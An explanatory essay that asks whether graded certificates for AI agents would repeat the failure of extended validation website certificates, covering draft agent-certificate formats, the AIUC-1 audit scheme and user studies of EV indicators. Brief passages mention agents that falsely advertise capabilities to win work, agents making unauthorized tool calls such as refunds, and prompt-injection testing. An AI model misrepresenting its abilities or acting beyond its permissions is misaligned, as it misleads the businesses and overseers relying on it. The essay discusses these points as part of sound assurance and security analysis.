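# Would certifying AI agents' behavior repeat the failure of extended validation certificates?

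## What a certificate claims, and what extended validation was

A digital certificate is a signed statement by an issuer that a named subject has certain properties. The most familiar ones are behind the padlock in a browser's address bar. Extended validation (EV) certificates are the premium grade of website certificate, issued only after the issuer checks which legal entity runs the site. Browsers used to show that entity's name beside the web address, starting with Internet Explorer 7 in February 2007, according to Microsoft's *Extended Validation Guidelines v1 Released!*. Safari later dropped the name, and in 2019 Chrome moved it into a dialog behind the lock icon because users "barely took notice", as the headline of The Register's *Google to bury indicator for Extended Validation certs in Chrome* put it.

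Companies and standards authors now propose graded certificates for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as buying, sending or running code for a person or organization. Such a certificate might carry an identity claim (who operates the agent or answers for it), a capability claim (what the agent can do) or a behavioral claim (that the agent will stay within stated limits in use). A shop whose customers send software to do their buying has to decide which software to serve, and a certificate is an obvious thing to ask for. Would the higher grades give the shop useful information, or would they fail as extended validation (EV) certificates did?

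### From application to reliance

Suppose a bookseller, Harbour Books Ltd, opens an online shop. Its staff generate a private key, which the company keeps secret, and a linked public key, which anyone may have. They send the public key to a certificate authority (CA), an organization that checks applicants and issues digital certificates. The CA must check that the applicant controls the shop's domain, often by giving it a random value to post on the website. The CA then signs a small file, the certificate, that ties the public key to the domain name and, in the higher tiers, to a company name. Harbour Books is the certificate's subject, and the CA is its issuer.

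When a visitor arrives, the shop's server sends the certificate to the visitor's browser. The browser checks that the server holds the matching private key, and that the signature leads back to a CA the browser already trusts. Usually a root CA signs a certificate for a subordinate CA, which signs the one for Harbour Books. The chain ends at a root certificate that comes with the browser or operating system. Each browser or operating system maker decides which CAs' root certificates to include through a process called a root program.

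Browser makers hold a good deal of power over CAs, because a CA that browsers stop trusting has very little left to sell. The common rules come from the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary organization of CAs and browser makers. But its *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the rulebook for website certificates in general, states that no CA has to follow the rules until software makers adopt and enforce them.

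A visitor deciding whether to type in a card number is the relying party, meaning the person, company or program that uses a certificate to make a decision. The CA/Browser Forum does not count a browser maker as a relying party when its software merely displays certificate information. This distinction is sensible because displaying the information is different from acting on it, as a browser does when it blocks a connection over a bad certificate.

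Harbour Books buys the certificate, so the CA's customer is the company it inspects. The inspection is meant to benefit the visitor, who pays nothing and has probably never heard of the CA.

A new website certificate may now last at most 200 days, and the Forum has scheduled cuts to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. A CA can also revoke a certificate, which means canceling it before it expires.

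### Three tiers of checking

Domain validation (DV) is the lowest tier. The CA checks only that the applicant controls the domain and, according to MozillaWiki, makes no claim about who operates the site. Software can do the whole job in minutes. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019), a study by a Google team, describes DV certificates as easy and inexpensive to get from a number of CAs, and the nonprofit CA Let's Encrypt gives them away. A swindler who registers a domain that looks like the bookseller's can get a DV certificate for it too, and that certificate would be accurate, because the swindler does control the domain.

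For organization validation (OV), the CA also confirms that a named organization exists and puts the name in the certificate. The evidence is typically a government record, a commercial database or a letter from a lawyer or accountant, and a CA may reuse it for up to 398 days. Browsers gave OV sites the same padlock as DV sites, so a visitor had to open the certificate to learn that the CA had checked the organization.

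EV exists largely because of that sameness. Redmond Magazine's *Eligibility Expands for IE Web Certificate* (2007) reports that issuers routinely verified sites' claimed identities until newer competitors cut costs by checking only that the applicant owned the domain name. The padlock looked the same after this change. EV partly restored the older checks, with stricter rules, a higher price and its own visible mark.

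The rulebook is the CA/Browser Forum's *Guidelines for the Issuance and Management of Extended Validation Certificates*, adopted on June 7, 2007, when the Forum's members were 27 CAs and four browser suppliers. For Harbour Books, the CA would have to check the company registry to confirm that the company exists under exactly that name, that it is not listed as inactive, and what its registration number is. The CA would look for the business address in an independent database or government tax records. If it found no listing, it could send someone to photograph the outside of the premises and the reception area or workspace, and to note whether the sign was permanent. The CA would also have to call the main telephone number and get an answer. If the company was less than three years old and missing from the databases, the CA would need proof of an active bank account.

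The CA would also have to establish the company's right to the domain and confirm, with someone other than the person signing the contract, that the signer could bind the company. It would check the company's name against lists of common phishing targets and government lists of prohibited parties. Finally, an employee who had collected none of the evidence would review the whole file for discrepancies. No single employee could both validate an application and authorize the certificate.

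Businesses without articles of incorporation went through a separate process, in which one of their principals had to appear in person before a notary, lawyer, accountant or CA employee with photo identification and at least two other documents, one of them from a financial institution. Microsoft had been running EV in Internet Explorer on a draft that admitted only incorporated businesses and government entities, which had worried some people.

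These checks took days or weeks, as Thompson and colleagues report, and buyers paid for them. In May 2009 VeriSign, then a leading CA, charged $995 a year for its standard EV certificate and $1,499 for a version that could force some older browsers to use stronger encryption. InternetNews' *EV-SSL Turns Two. Are You Buying?* gives GoDaddy's lower prices as $29 for the most basic certificate and $499 for EV, roughly seventeen times as much. The higher price paid for the checks and the green address bar that came with them, not for proportionally better encryption.

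The browser makers controlled that display from the start. Each CA marks its EV certificates with an identifier, and the browser maker keeps a list of which identifiers it accepts from which root CAs. If a CA's identifier wasn't on the list, its certificates produced no green bar, even if the CA had done every required check.

### What the tier was for, and what it left out

The CA/Browser Forum gave EV two primary purposes. One was to enable encryption, which a DV certificate also does. The other was to give a browser's user "reasonable assurance" that a specific legal entity, identified by name, address and registration number, controls the website. The Forum also listed secondary purposes. It hoped EV might make phishing harder, give companies a tool to identify themselves to customers, and help the police find and pursue whoever was behind a fraudulent site.

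After the purposes comes a list of exclusions. EV certificates concern the identity of the subject, the Forum wrote, and "not on the behavior of the Subject". An issuer therefore gives no assurance that the subject

- is actively engaged in doing business,
- complies with the law,
- is trustworthy, honest or reputable in its dealings, or
- is safe to do business with.

The July 2026 version of the CA/Browser Forum's *Guidelines for the Issuance and Management of Extended Validation Certificates* keeps all four exclusions, now under the heading "Prohibited certificate uses".

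Some of the rules touch on conduct. The CA sometimes checks for a bank account, the company agrees by contract to use the certificate lawfully, and the CA must revoke the certificate on reasonable evidence of misuse. But the CA makes no promise to visitors about how the company will behave. It warrants only that it followed the procedure and that the facts about the company were true on the day of issue. A fraudster willing to register a company, rent an office and open a bank account could meet that standard, and every line of the certificate would be true.

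The people selling EV were less careful. In a press release, VeriSign promised shoppers visible assurance that "they are dealing with a reputable e-commerce site". VeriSign was a member of the Forum, which lists "reputable" among the things an EV certificate does not mean. So site owners heard that they were buying a reputation for good conduct, when issuers vouched only for a name and an address.

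Even the name on a certificate could confuse people. Thompson and colleagues give the example of the personal finance site mint.com. Its certificate correctly named Intuit Inc., but that didn't help customers who had never heard of Intuit.

For AI agents, the exclusions are the most important part of the EV rulebook. Certifying who operates an agent would repeat what EV did, but certifying the agent's behavior would mean making a promise that CAs and browser makers considered and rejected in 2007, even for companies they could telephone and visit.

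### Five conditions for a tier to inform anyone

A tier is a grade of certificate that claims more checking, or a stronger property, than the grade below. A relying party learns something from the tier only if all of the following conditions hold.

1. The claim is true of those who carry the certificate.
2. The relying party notices it.
3. Noticing it changes a decision.
4. The claim stays true once people gain by faking it.
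5. Someone with the power to act responds when it is false.

Truth appears twice because a new label attracts little cheating. While few people look for it, few have any reason to counterfeit it or to qualify for it in bad faith, so early holders can be honest. Once relying parties start treating holders better, people have a reason to cheat, and a check that worked in the first year may stop working.

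To notice the mark, a shopper has to see it, know what it means and remember it at the right moment, whereas a program reads whatever its developers coded it to read, every time, and ignores the rest.

The CA/Browser Forum required CAs to begin investigating any complaint about an EV certificate within twenty-four hours. It also advised them to give a police report of illegal activity more weight than a complaint from a consumer whose goods never arrived. But the CA is judging its own paying customer, and if it does nothing, dealing with the complaint is left to the root programs.

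The third condition is the easiest to overlook, because a certificate can be accurate, visible and hard to fake and still fail it. Suppose a merchant earns $5 on each honest order from an AI agent and loses $100 on each fraudulent one. If *p* is the share of orders that are honest, accepting them is profitable when 5*p* is greater than 100(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 95.2%. Suppose also that half the orders come from certified agents and 99% of those are honest, while the other half come from uncertified agents and 97% of those are honest. The certificate is informative, since fraud is three times as common without it. But the merchant makes an average of $3.95 on a certified order and $1.85 on an uncertified one, so it accepts both, as it would have if certificates didn't exist. The certificate is worth nothing to this merchant, and making it more accurate would not help as long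 as uncertified orders were still profitable.

Now suppose a fraudulent order costs $200. Certified orders still earn $2.95 on average, but uncertified ones lose $1.15. Without certificates, the merchant would accept every order and make $900 on a thousand orders. With them, the merchant turns away the 500 uncertified orders and makes $1,475. The certificate is worth $575 because fraud now costs more; its accuracy hasn't changed.

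Decisions short of refusal also count. A merchant might cap what uncertified agents can spend, or send their orders to a human for review. A certificate that isn't used at checkout can still be useful later, if the name in it lets the merchant recover money or the police find someone. That was one of EV's stated purposes, so it is a fair objection to judging EV only by what shoppers did at the moment of purchase. But the same test applies later: someone must actually use the name to do something they could not otherwise have done.

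## The certificates now proposed for AI agents

The identity certificates exist mainly as drafts, the capability credential is a research prototype, and the behavioral certificate is already on sale. The proposals also differ in how much the issuer checks, which is hard to judge from the names of the grades.

### Sharif's tiers and trust levels

The proposal closest to EV is *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026). X.509 is the file format that website certificates use. Raza Sharif, of the London company CyberSecAI, posted this version on July 31, 2026 with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. It is an individual Internet-Draft, which is one person's proposal and not a standard, so no CA has to follow it. It expires in January 2027.

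Sharif adapts the web's three certificate tiers and gives them nearly the same names. An Agent-Validated certificate requires the CA to check the agent's name and confirm that it belongs with a particular key pair. An Organization-Agent-Validated certificate also requires the CA to check the identity of the organization operating the agent. An Extended-Agent-Validated certificate requires "extended due diligence" on the agent, its operator, the organization and the "operational context". A separate category covers agents that work without a human operator.

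The EV rulebook specified which registries CAs had to search, whom they had to telephone and what they had to photograph. Sharif describes the extended tier in one sentence. A CA may not claim a tier unless its published practices meet that tier's requirements, but the extended tier has hardly any so far. One CA might visit the company and another might read its website, and both could sell the result as Extended-Agent-Validated.

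Each certificate also has a trust level, which is a different scale. It sets the most that an agent may do:

- Level 0 ("unknown"): read and monitor.
- Level 1 ("registered"): also search, summarize and send alerts.
- Level 2 ("verified"): also send messages, and create or update records.
- Level 3 ("trusted"): also pay, purchase and approve purchase orders.
- Level 4 ("critical"): also delete data, deploy software and make large payments, but only with explicit human approval.

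Sharif doesn't say which tier of checks each level of authority requires, so a CA could issue a level 4 certificate after the lowest tier. The label "trusted" means only that the agent's owner has authorized it to handle money. "Verified" means that the agent has passed additional checks, which "may" include sanctions screening or validation of the owner, so neither is required.

Sharif acknowledges that a compromised platform, meaning the software that manages agents and requests their certificates, could ask for levels that are too high. Sharif recommends that CAs limit the rate of requests and look for anomalies, such as a sudden rise in level 3 and 4 requests from one platform. That might catch an intruder who had taken over a platform, but it wouldn't catch a platform that had inflated its levels steadily from the first day.

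The certificate also lists the agent's "capabilities", which Sharif defines as named permissions. An agent with "negotiate" on its list is allowed to negotiate, but may do it badly. The CA must check that each entry has the right format (lowercase letters, digits and underscores, up to 64 characters) but need not check that the entries are correct. Sharif leaves that to the platform and the relying party. An empty list gives an agent more freedom, because only its trust level then restricts it, though Sharif recommends against this in live use.

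### A purchasing bot's certificate, field by field

Sharif's appendix has a sample certificate for "procurement-bot" that lists Samsung Electronics as the bot's operator and CrossCert, a Korean CA, as the issuer. Sharif does not report that either company uses the format. Suppose the bot tries to order 300 engineering textbooks from Harbour Books, and the shop's software opens the certificate.

| Field | Sample value | What stands behind it |
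|---|---|---|
| Issuer | CrossCert | The shop's software can check the signature, if the shop trusts CrossCert |
| Public key | A 256-bit key | The shop's software can check that the bot holds the matching private key |
| Domain in the agent's identifier | samsung.com | The CA must check that the organization controls it |
| Agent name | procurement-bot | The CA ties it to the key; the owner chose it |
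| Organization | Samsung Electronics | The CA should check it, and must do so for the organization tier |
| Owner | Samsung Electronics, Semiconductor Division | Assertion; the division should fit the organization's name |
| Platform | AgentPass v1.0 | The CA must check that an authorized platform made the request; the version is an assertion |
| Trust level | 2 | Permission |
| Capabilities | search_suppliers, negotiate, purchase, approve_po | Permissions; the CA checks only the format |
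| Delegation depth | 2 | Permission to create other agents, up to two steps down |
| Kill switch | A web address at Samsung | Assertion; the CA's required steps do not include trying it |
| Agent class | 9 (procurement) | Assertion |

The shop gets a key, a domain and perhaps a company, which are all useful. But nothing in the table is about ability in the ordinary sense, such as how often the bot orders the wrong edition or pays twice. The table also includes no claims about behavior, unless one counts the permissions, which set out what Samsung allows but not what the bot will do.

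The sample also conflicts with Sharif's own rules. The bot has trust level 2, but "purchase" and "approve_po" require level 3. A relying party must check both the level and the list, and reject the request if either check fails. So if Harbour Books followed the draft, it would reject the bot's purchases. The sample also lacks the identifier that shows which validation tier the CA applied, although Sharif requires one in every certificate. Without it, the shop can't tell whether CrossCert checked Samsung's identity or only its domain.

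A later version of the draft could correct these slips. But an agent's trust level and its list of permissions have to agree, and the format doesn't enforce this. If the only worked example lists permissions above the bot's trust level, operators filling in thousands of certificates will probably make the same mistake.

The rules for delegation are better. When an agent creates a child agent, the child's trust level can't exceed the parent's, its permissions must be a subset of the parent's, and it must have fewer delegation steps left than the parent. Software can check these rules by comparing the two certificates, without anyone judging whether either agent is good.

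### AGTP-CERT and agent cards

*AGTP Agent Certificate Extension* (Hood, 2026) is, like Sharif's proposal, one person's draft, and it explicitly bases its reasoning on website certificates. The Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP) is Hood's proposed way for agents to communicate. In the basic version, an agent declares its identifier, owner and permitted scope with every request, and the server logs them without verifying them. Hood thinks this is enough for many uses but too weak for payments, healthcare or legal work. The extension (AGTP-CERT) puts the same three items into a certificate.

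An agent CA would check a signed file called an Agent Genesis, which records the agent's origin, owner and scope. The agent's identifier is a hash of that file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents. Harbour Books could use it to confirm that today's agent has the same record as last week's, but a matching hash is not evidence that the record was true. Hood compares checking this file to checking control of a domain, which is what a website CA does for the web's lowest tier of certificate.

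Hood has three trust tiers, numbered in the reverse order of Sharif's, with tier 1 the highest. For tier 1, the CA verifies the agent through the domain name system, a log or both. For tier 2 it confirms "organizational assertions", and for tier 3, which is for experimental agents, the checks may be lighter. Hood recommends, but does not require, that tier 1 issuers verify identity independently instead of relying solely on what the operator asserts. Elsewhere in the draft, the "governance platform" that registers an agent also fills in the certificate from its own records and signs it, so the platform would be certifying information it supplied itself.

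The two drafts also differ in how older software would handle their certificates. Under X.509's rules, software must reject a certificate if it doesn't recognize a field marked "critical", but may ignore any other unfamiliar field. Hood's draft marks the identifier, owner and scope as critical but leaves the trust tier non-critical. Sharif's draft makes the whole agent extension non-critical so that existing software will accept the certificates. A shop with older software could then accept procurement-bot's certificate without reading its trust level or permissions.

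Hood also plans a public log of issued certificates, modeled on Certificate Transparency, whose public logs let outsiders look for wrongly issued website certificates. Under the draft, relying parties must not base trust decisions on a certificate's log receipt until a later version sets out how to verify it.

An agent card describes an agent's skills and tools. The agent's own side publishes it, without an issuer, and other agents may use it to decide who gets a job. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the security firm Trustwave of cards in the Agent-to-Agent protocol, which found that a malicious agent could win most of the work by advertising capabilities it didn't have. An identity certificate would not have stopped it, because the agent didn't need to lie about who it was.

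### A benchmark score as a capability claim

AgentDID is Xu and colleagues' attempt to deal with that problem. Each agent gets an identifier registered on a blockchain, so that no single company controls it, and then collects signed credentials from issuers. The issuer works through the agent's claims in order:

1. It confirms who created the agent, using a trusted registry or a website with a verified owner, and gets a signed statement from that party.
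2. It sends the agent a fresh prompt and looks for a watermark in the reply. The watermark is a hidden pattern in the text of a particular model, which anyone can detect using public information.
3. It sends test queries to each tool that the agent claims to have.
4. It runs a standard benchmark and records the score.

The sample credential gives an agent 0.785 out of 1 on AgentBench, a set of tasks for agents built on language models. It also lists the benchmark's version, a link to the full report and four component scores: 0.82 for planning, 0.75 for using tools in a simulated shop, 0.68 for working with an operating system and 0.89 for lateral thinking. The overall score is the average of the four, and would be 0.75 without the lateral thinking puzzles. A company that wants the agent to manage its servers should care most about the operating system score.

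This is a proper capability claim, because the issuer has measured something. Harbour Books would still have trouble using it. It would need to know roughly what share of real orders will go wrong, and a score of 0.75 in a simulated shop doesn't mean that a quarter of them will.

The score can also go out of date quickly. An agent passes the watermark check if it can produce text from the claimed model when the issuer asks. Its operator could switch to a cheaper model the next day, and the credential would still carry the old score. Xu and colleagues partly address this with a test that the other party runs when dealing with the agent. That party sends a small task, such as summarizing a passage, looking up the date and computing a hash with named tools, and sets a time limit. Passing shows that the agent is running and its tools work, but a cheaper model might also pass.

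The security proof assumes that issuers do their job correctly. It covers forged and misused credentials, but not an issuer that runs the benchmark carelessly or grades a customer leniently. The experiments measured performance on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain, where operations took seconds and cost less than a dollar. Low issuance costs are useful, but cost was not the main difficulty in certifying what an agent can do.

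### How AIUC-1 certifies behavior

AIUC-1 is a standard and certificate from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup that launched it in 2025. Its supporters often compare it to SOC 2, the audit report that software vendors show to corporate customers. An AIUC-1 certificate applies to a particular agent as a company has set it up, with its model, tools and permissions, so of the certificates in this section it comes closest to a claim about how an agent behaves.

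The process begins with choosing which agent to assess. According to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026), AIUC's staff look for gaps and help the company fix them, and AIUC then tests the agent. An auditor reviews the evidence, and AIUC issues the certificate after reviewing the material. Sigman, whose firm Schellman is one of the auditors, writes that most organizations finish in four to eight weeks. The audit recurs every year, and the technical tests recur at least every three months.

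The July 15, 2026 release, which AIUC attached to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, has 51 active requirements. Six of them call for outside testing at least quarterly:

- resistance to attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent reads;
- harmful outputs;
- outputs outside the agent's intended scope;
- further high-risk outputs that the company has defined;
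- hallucinations, meaning false statements presented as fact; and
- tool calls, including unauthorized actions and access to restricted information.

The last of these matters most to a shop. AIUC gives the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorized refund. The auditor would look at which tools the agent may use, its transaction limits and its records of past calls. A tester would then try to make it take unauthorized actions. EV included no such test, since a CA checked that a company had an office but not whether its staff could be persuaded to give away money.

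Most of the other requirements concern safeguards and paperwork. For example, a company must limit the agent's access to data, and an auditor can inspect the settings. It must also have written plans for security breaches and harmful outputs, a policy on acceptable use, and a record of where it processes data. To prevent catastrophic misuse, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, the company must "implement or document guardrails". Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and societal risk.

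Several things that a relying party might take for granted are optional under AIUC-1, including a way for users to pause or stop the agent, human approval before it uses a sensitive tool, agent cards, and a verifiable identity for each agent. Harbour Books could therefore meet an agent whose vendor holds an AIUC-1 certificate and have no way to confirm that it is the agent AIUC tested.

The controls for the quarterly tests call for qualified assessors, regular testing, and records of the results and fixes, but they set no maximum failure rate. For hallucinations, myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations* lists a report of the test results as the required evidence. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. That is good advice for a bank choosing a supplier, but a shop taking an order from an unfamiliar agent isn't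 going to request a report first.

An agent can also change a lot in the three months between outside tests. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a new model, prompt, tool or permission should lead a financial institution to reassess the affected parts of a system. AIUC-1 requires companies to decide which changes need approval and to test those changes internally. So between outside tests, the relying party depends on the vendor's judgment of what counts as a big change.

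Zeltser worries most that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that certification makes available. Vendors choose their own auditors and which of their agents to submit. Like a CA, AIUC inspects its own customers, and also helps them prepare for its tests. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and has warned that relying on a few assurance providers can create "correlated false confidence".

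AIUC is also fairly careful about what the certificate means. It told the Board that certification ordinarily shows that something meets specified criteria and should not imply a guarantee of safety. BSI, the British standards company that audits operational controls for the scheme, is bolder. It advertises in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* that certification helps companies show their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". VeriSign also went from meeting criteria to a broader assurance when it sold EV as a sign of a reputable business.

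### What a buyer sees in the STAR registry

The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, runs a public registry called STAR in which technology suppliers describe their security controls. The first level requires a self-assessment, and the second requires an assessment by an outside party. STAR for AI extends the registry to AI systems, using the Alliance's list of AI controls. The levels reflect how a company's controls were assessed, so a higher level doesn't show that the company's agents behave better.

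On June 30, 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that companies already in the registry could add an AIUC-1 "trustmark" if they held the certificate. The Alliance said this would make it easier to assess how trustworthy a provider's agents are. The Alliance is also a contributor to AIUC-1, so its endorsement is not fully independent.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025) covers a company that sells AI coaching and quality checks for sales teams. Its AIUC-1 entry gives the version of the standard, a general description of the scheme and a date, but not the version of the agent, the tools it had or its results in any test. The date is July 21, 2025, almost a year before the Alliance announced that it would list AIUC-1 certificates, so it is unclear what happened on that day. The listing shows a buyer that Alpharun has the mark, but the buyer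 must ask Alpharun for the missing details.

### Public bodies and the number of holders

Public bodies have been more cautious. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published draft practices for the use of AI on June 10, 2026. According to AIUC's summary, they cover agents' identity and access rights, limits on transactions and kill switches. Under the draft, a bank may consider certifications, among other things, when it buys from a supplier. But the Board observed that existing assurance tools may not show whether an agent can be integrated safely into a bank's systems, which leaves the bank, as the relying party, to check this itself.

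In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has an AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's established AI risk framework is guidance that does not lead directly to a certificate, as Zeltser notes. The same is true of its draft profile on AI and cybersecurity, so neither document gives a shop a grade to check when it deals with an agent.

The number of holders seems small, though firm totals are hard to find. Companies that say they hold AIUC-1 certificates include the voice AI company ElevenLabs and the image-generation company Recraft. ElevenLabs' *What is AIUC-1* reports that the company's agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. A buyer would also want to know how many of those tests the agents failed. Neither Sharif nor Hood gives a figure for agents carrying their certificates, and AgentDID's were on a test network.

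With so few holders, and so little yet to gain by cheating, a good early record would prove little.

### The case for agent certificates

The proponents' best argument is that current practice is poor. Many agents identify themselves with API keys or similar tokens, which work for anyone who copies them. If procurement-bot's order is a mistake, Harbour Books may have only a token and an account name as evidence. With a signed order and a certificate, it could show that the holder of a particular key placed the order. If the CA had checked the organization, the shop would also know whom to bill. Samsung could still reply that someone stole the key, but that is a narrower argument than denying that the bot was its own.

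Another benefit of certificates is that they can be revoked. Sharif points out that an operator today can shut down a misbehaving agent on its own platform while other systems go on accepting it. Sharif wants CAs to publish a revocation within 60 seconds and relying parties to check on every interaction. Hood sets a target of 30 seconds for ending sessions already in progress. These are targets in drafts, not measurements, and an agent can do plenty of damage in 30 seconds. Meeting them would still be a large improvement on emailing every shop the agent has visited.

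A common format would let a shop write one program to read every agent's certificate. Proponents can also reasonably argue that agents' certificates would not go unnoticed as EV certificates did, because software would read them. But several formats already exist. Sharif and Hood number their grades in opposite directions, and Sharif's draft gives two different numerical identifiers for its main extension, so two programs could both follow the draft and still fail to recognize each other's certificates.

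The argument for certifying agents' behavior is that it saves work. Without a certificate, each company buying an agent might send the vendor a long questionnaire and arrange its own tests. ElevenLabs argues that independent standards let businesses adopt payment and cloud systems without extensively vetting each one. Even an imperfect shared audit can be worthwhile for that reason, provided that buyers read what it covered.

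Most of this supports issuing certificates, but much less of it supports grading them. A CA can revoke a lowest-tier certificate as fast as a highest-tier one, and both use the same file format. Attribution does improve at the organization tier, because the shop then has a checked name to pursue. To justify its extra fee, the extended tier would have to add something beyond that name, and Sharif has yet to specify what more the CA would do.

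## Experiments on whether people act on a certificate's tier

Between 2006 and 2019, researchers ran four sets of experiments to test whether people noticed the EV display in their browsers and whether it changed their behavior. The studies grew from 27 people in a lab to millions of Chrome users. None of them found that the display helped people avoid a fraudulent site.

### A fake bank spelled with two v's

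The first experiment took place in September 2006, a few months before Internet Explorer 7 began showing EV names to the public. Jackson, Simon and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks*, asked 27 people to sort 12 web pages into real and fake. Participants first logged in to the real PayPal and Bank of the West sites with made-up accounts, so that they knew what to expect. The researchers split them into three groups:

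- The trained group saw the green EV address bar on the real sites, after reading Microsoft's help pages about it and about the browser's phishing warnings.
- The untrained group saw the green bar but got no explanation.
- The control group never saw the green bar.

Some of the fakes used lookalike domains, such as "bankofthevvest" with two v's in place of the w. Others used a picture-in-picture attack, in which a web page shows a convincing imitation of a browser window, with its own address bar and padlock.

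Extended validation didn't help participants identify either attack. The untrained group did about as well as the control group, and none of its members reported using the address bar's color. The picture-in-picture pages fooled 63% of participants, even when the fake window was a different color from the real ones. Only three people caught all three of those pages. Two did so by trying browser features that the imitation lacked, and the third by distrusting every pop-up window.

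The trained group was more likely than the control group to accept both the picture-in-picture fakes and a real PayPal page that looked odd. The help pages had described the phishing warnings as well as the green bar, and several people concluded that every fake would trigger a warning. When no warning came, they assumed the page was real and ignored the missing green bar. Because the training covered both features, the experiment can't show what would have happened if people had learned only about EV.

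The warnings worked much better. Lookalike domains fooled people 48% of the time without a warning and 11% with a yellow "suspicious page" warning. The comparison is imperfect because the lookalikes with warnings imitated PayPal, while those without imitated Bank of the West, which no participant had heard of before the study. But people with PayPal accounts were not significantly better at judging the PayPal pages, so the warning probably explains most of the difference.

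The study was small, with an average of nine people per group. If half of one group fell for a particular fake, a study of this size would be likely to detect a difference only if almost nobody in another group fell for it. The results are therefore decent evidence against a dramatic benefit from EV, but the study could easily have missed a modest one. But participants knew they were looking for fakes, while people paying a bill at home usually aren't looking for them. Jackson and colleagues therefore regarded their results as an upper limit on how well the indicators work, though they thought EV might do better once the public got used to it.

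Within months, Hallam-Baker (2007), who worked for VeriSign, replied on a web standards mailing list that he would class the paper as an attack on "the IE7 EV experience" and not on the concept of an EV certificate. He added that he didn't see how he would fool himself into believing in a browser inside a browser that he had opened from an email. Most of the participants had been fooled, so an expert's confidence is a poor guide here. His main point is still reasonable, because a certificate can be sound even if a browser displays it badly, and this experiment tested only one display. If he was right, people should use EV once someone designs a better display.

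### Three green lights

Two studies at Carleton University in Canada tried better designs. *Exploring User Reactions to New Browser Cues for Extended Validation Certificates* (Sobey, Biddle and colleagues, 2008) tested Firefox 3 before its release. In that browser, clicking a small area to the left of the web address opened a box describing the site's certificate. The researchers built an alternative version with a white "identity confidence" button and three green lights. One light meant no certificate from a CA, two meant an ordinary certificate, and three meant EV.

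Twenty-eight people, nearly all students, looked up prices in seven mock computer shops. After each shop, they rated from 1 to 10 how willing they would be to buy there with their own credit card. An eye tracker recorded their gaze fifty times a second. Half of the participants heard beforehand that the researchers were interested in several aspects of the sites, including "trust in the site's authenticity".

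Nobody noticed Mozilla's indicator. Fifteen people noticed the green lights (six of the 14 without the hint and nine of the 14 with it), and eye-tracking data confirmed their accounts. Only three of the fifteen used the lights when deciding how far to trust a shop. Nobody clicked on either design to see the details behind it. At the end, the researchers showed everyone both designs and asked which they would want at home. Of the 28 people, 22 chose the lights, a result that on its own would have made the redesign look very successful.

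The credit card ratings are more informative about tiers. Eleven participants looked at some security indicator, such as the padlock, during every task. Their average rating was 3.41 for shops without encryption, 5.50 for shops with an ordinary certificate and 5.95 for shops with EV. Only the first increase was statistically significant. These participants did care about security, but they acted on whether a shop had encryption, which even the cheapest certificate provided.

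Participants also spent little time looking at any part of the browser outside the web page. The share was about 9% for those who looked at security indicators and 3.5% for the others. Several participants said they had looked for security logos or reassuring statements in the page itself, which a swindler can copy in minutes.

Some people noticed the lights only near the end of the hour, so others might have noticed them with more time. Twenty of the 28 didn't normally use Firefox, and nobody had explained what the third light meant. Nobody risked any money. The study also included no fraudulent shops, so it couldn't show whether the lights would have helped the three people who used them make better decisions.

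Biddle, van Oorschot and colleagues (2009), in *Browser Interfaces and Extended Validation SSL Certificates*, showed 40 people still images of the boxes that open when a user clicks on the padlock, and asked what the boxes meant. Participants therefore did not have to notice the boxes on their own. Some images came from Internet Explorer 7. The researchers designed the others, which put the site's identity in one half and the privacy of the connection in the other, and avoided the words "certificate" and "encryption".

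The new boxes were clearer than Microsoft's. With an EV certificate, 38 of the 40 participants correctly answered that data sent to the site was safe from interception, compared with 29 for Microsoft's box. For a self-signed certificate, which a site's operator makes without a CA, 26 answered correctly with the new boxes and 2 with Microsoft's.

But those questions were about encryption, which every tier provides. On identity, the redesigned EV box did not significantly change how easily participants found the site's owner, how well they thought they understood that information, how certain they were of it, or how willing they would be to enter their bank password. Participants slightly preferred Microsoft's set overall because they liked its colors and found it familiar.

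Hallam-Baker was therefore partly right, because a better design got more people to notice the indicator and better wording helped them understand it. But neither study found that many people used the identity information to make decisions, and neither tested participants with a fake site.

### Chrome hides the name from one user in a hundred

Because Google controlled the browser, it could test what the lab studies could not: how people act with their own money on sites they use every day. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid the company name on EV sites from 1% of its users and kept showing it to another 1%. Thompson and colleagues compared the two groups, each with millions of copies of the browser.

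The idea was to imitate a perfect copy of a site, with only the name missing. If people relied on the name, some of those who no longer saw it should have hesitated to fill in a form or give a card number.

| On EV sites | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Forms submitted, per page visit | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Saved card details accepted, when Chrome offered them | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Downloads started, per page visit | 3.77% | 3.44% |
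| Visits that ended with closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Page Info opened, per page visit | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last difference is statistically significant. For forms, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.30 percentage points to a rise of 0.37. So hiding the name probably stopped fewer than one form submission in a hundred, if it stopped any. The estimate for card details is less precise, and a fall of about 1.2 points is possible.

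Page Info is the box that opens when a user clicks the padlock or the company name. People opened it about twelve times as often when the name was showing, but hardly any of them did anything inside it. They opened the certificate's details on about 22 of every million page visits with the name and 17 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data fit two explanations: the name may have made people curious, or it may have been easier to click by accident because it was larger.

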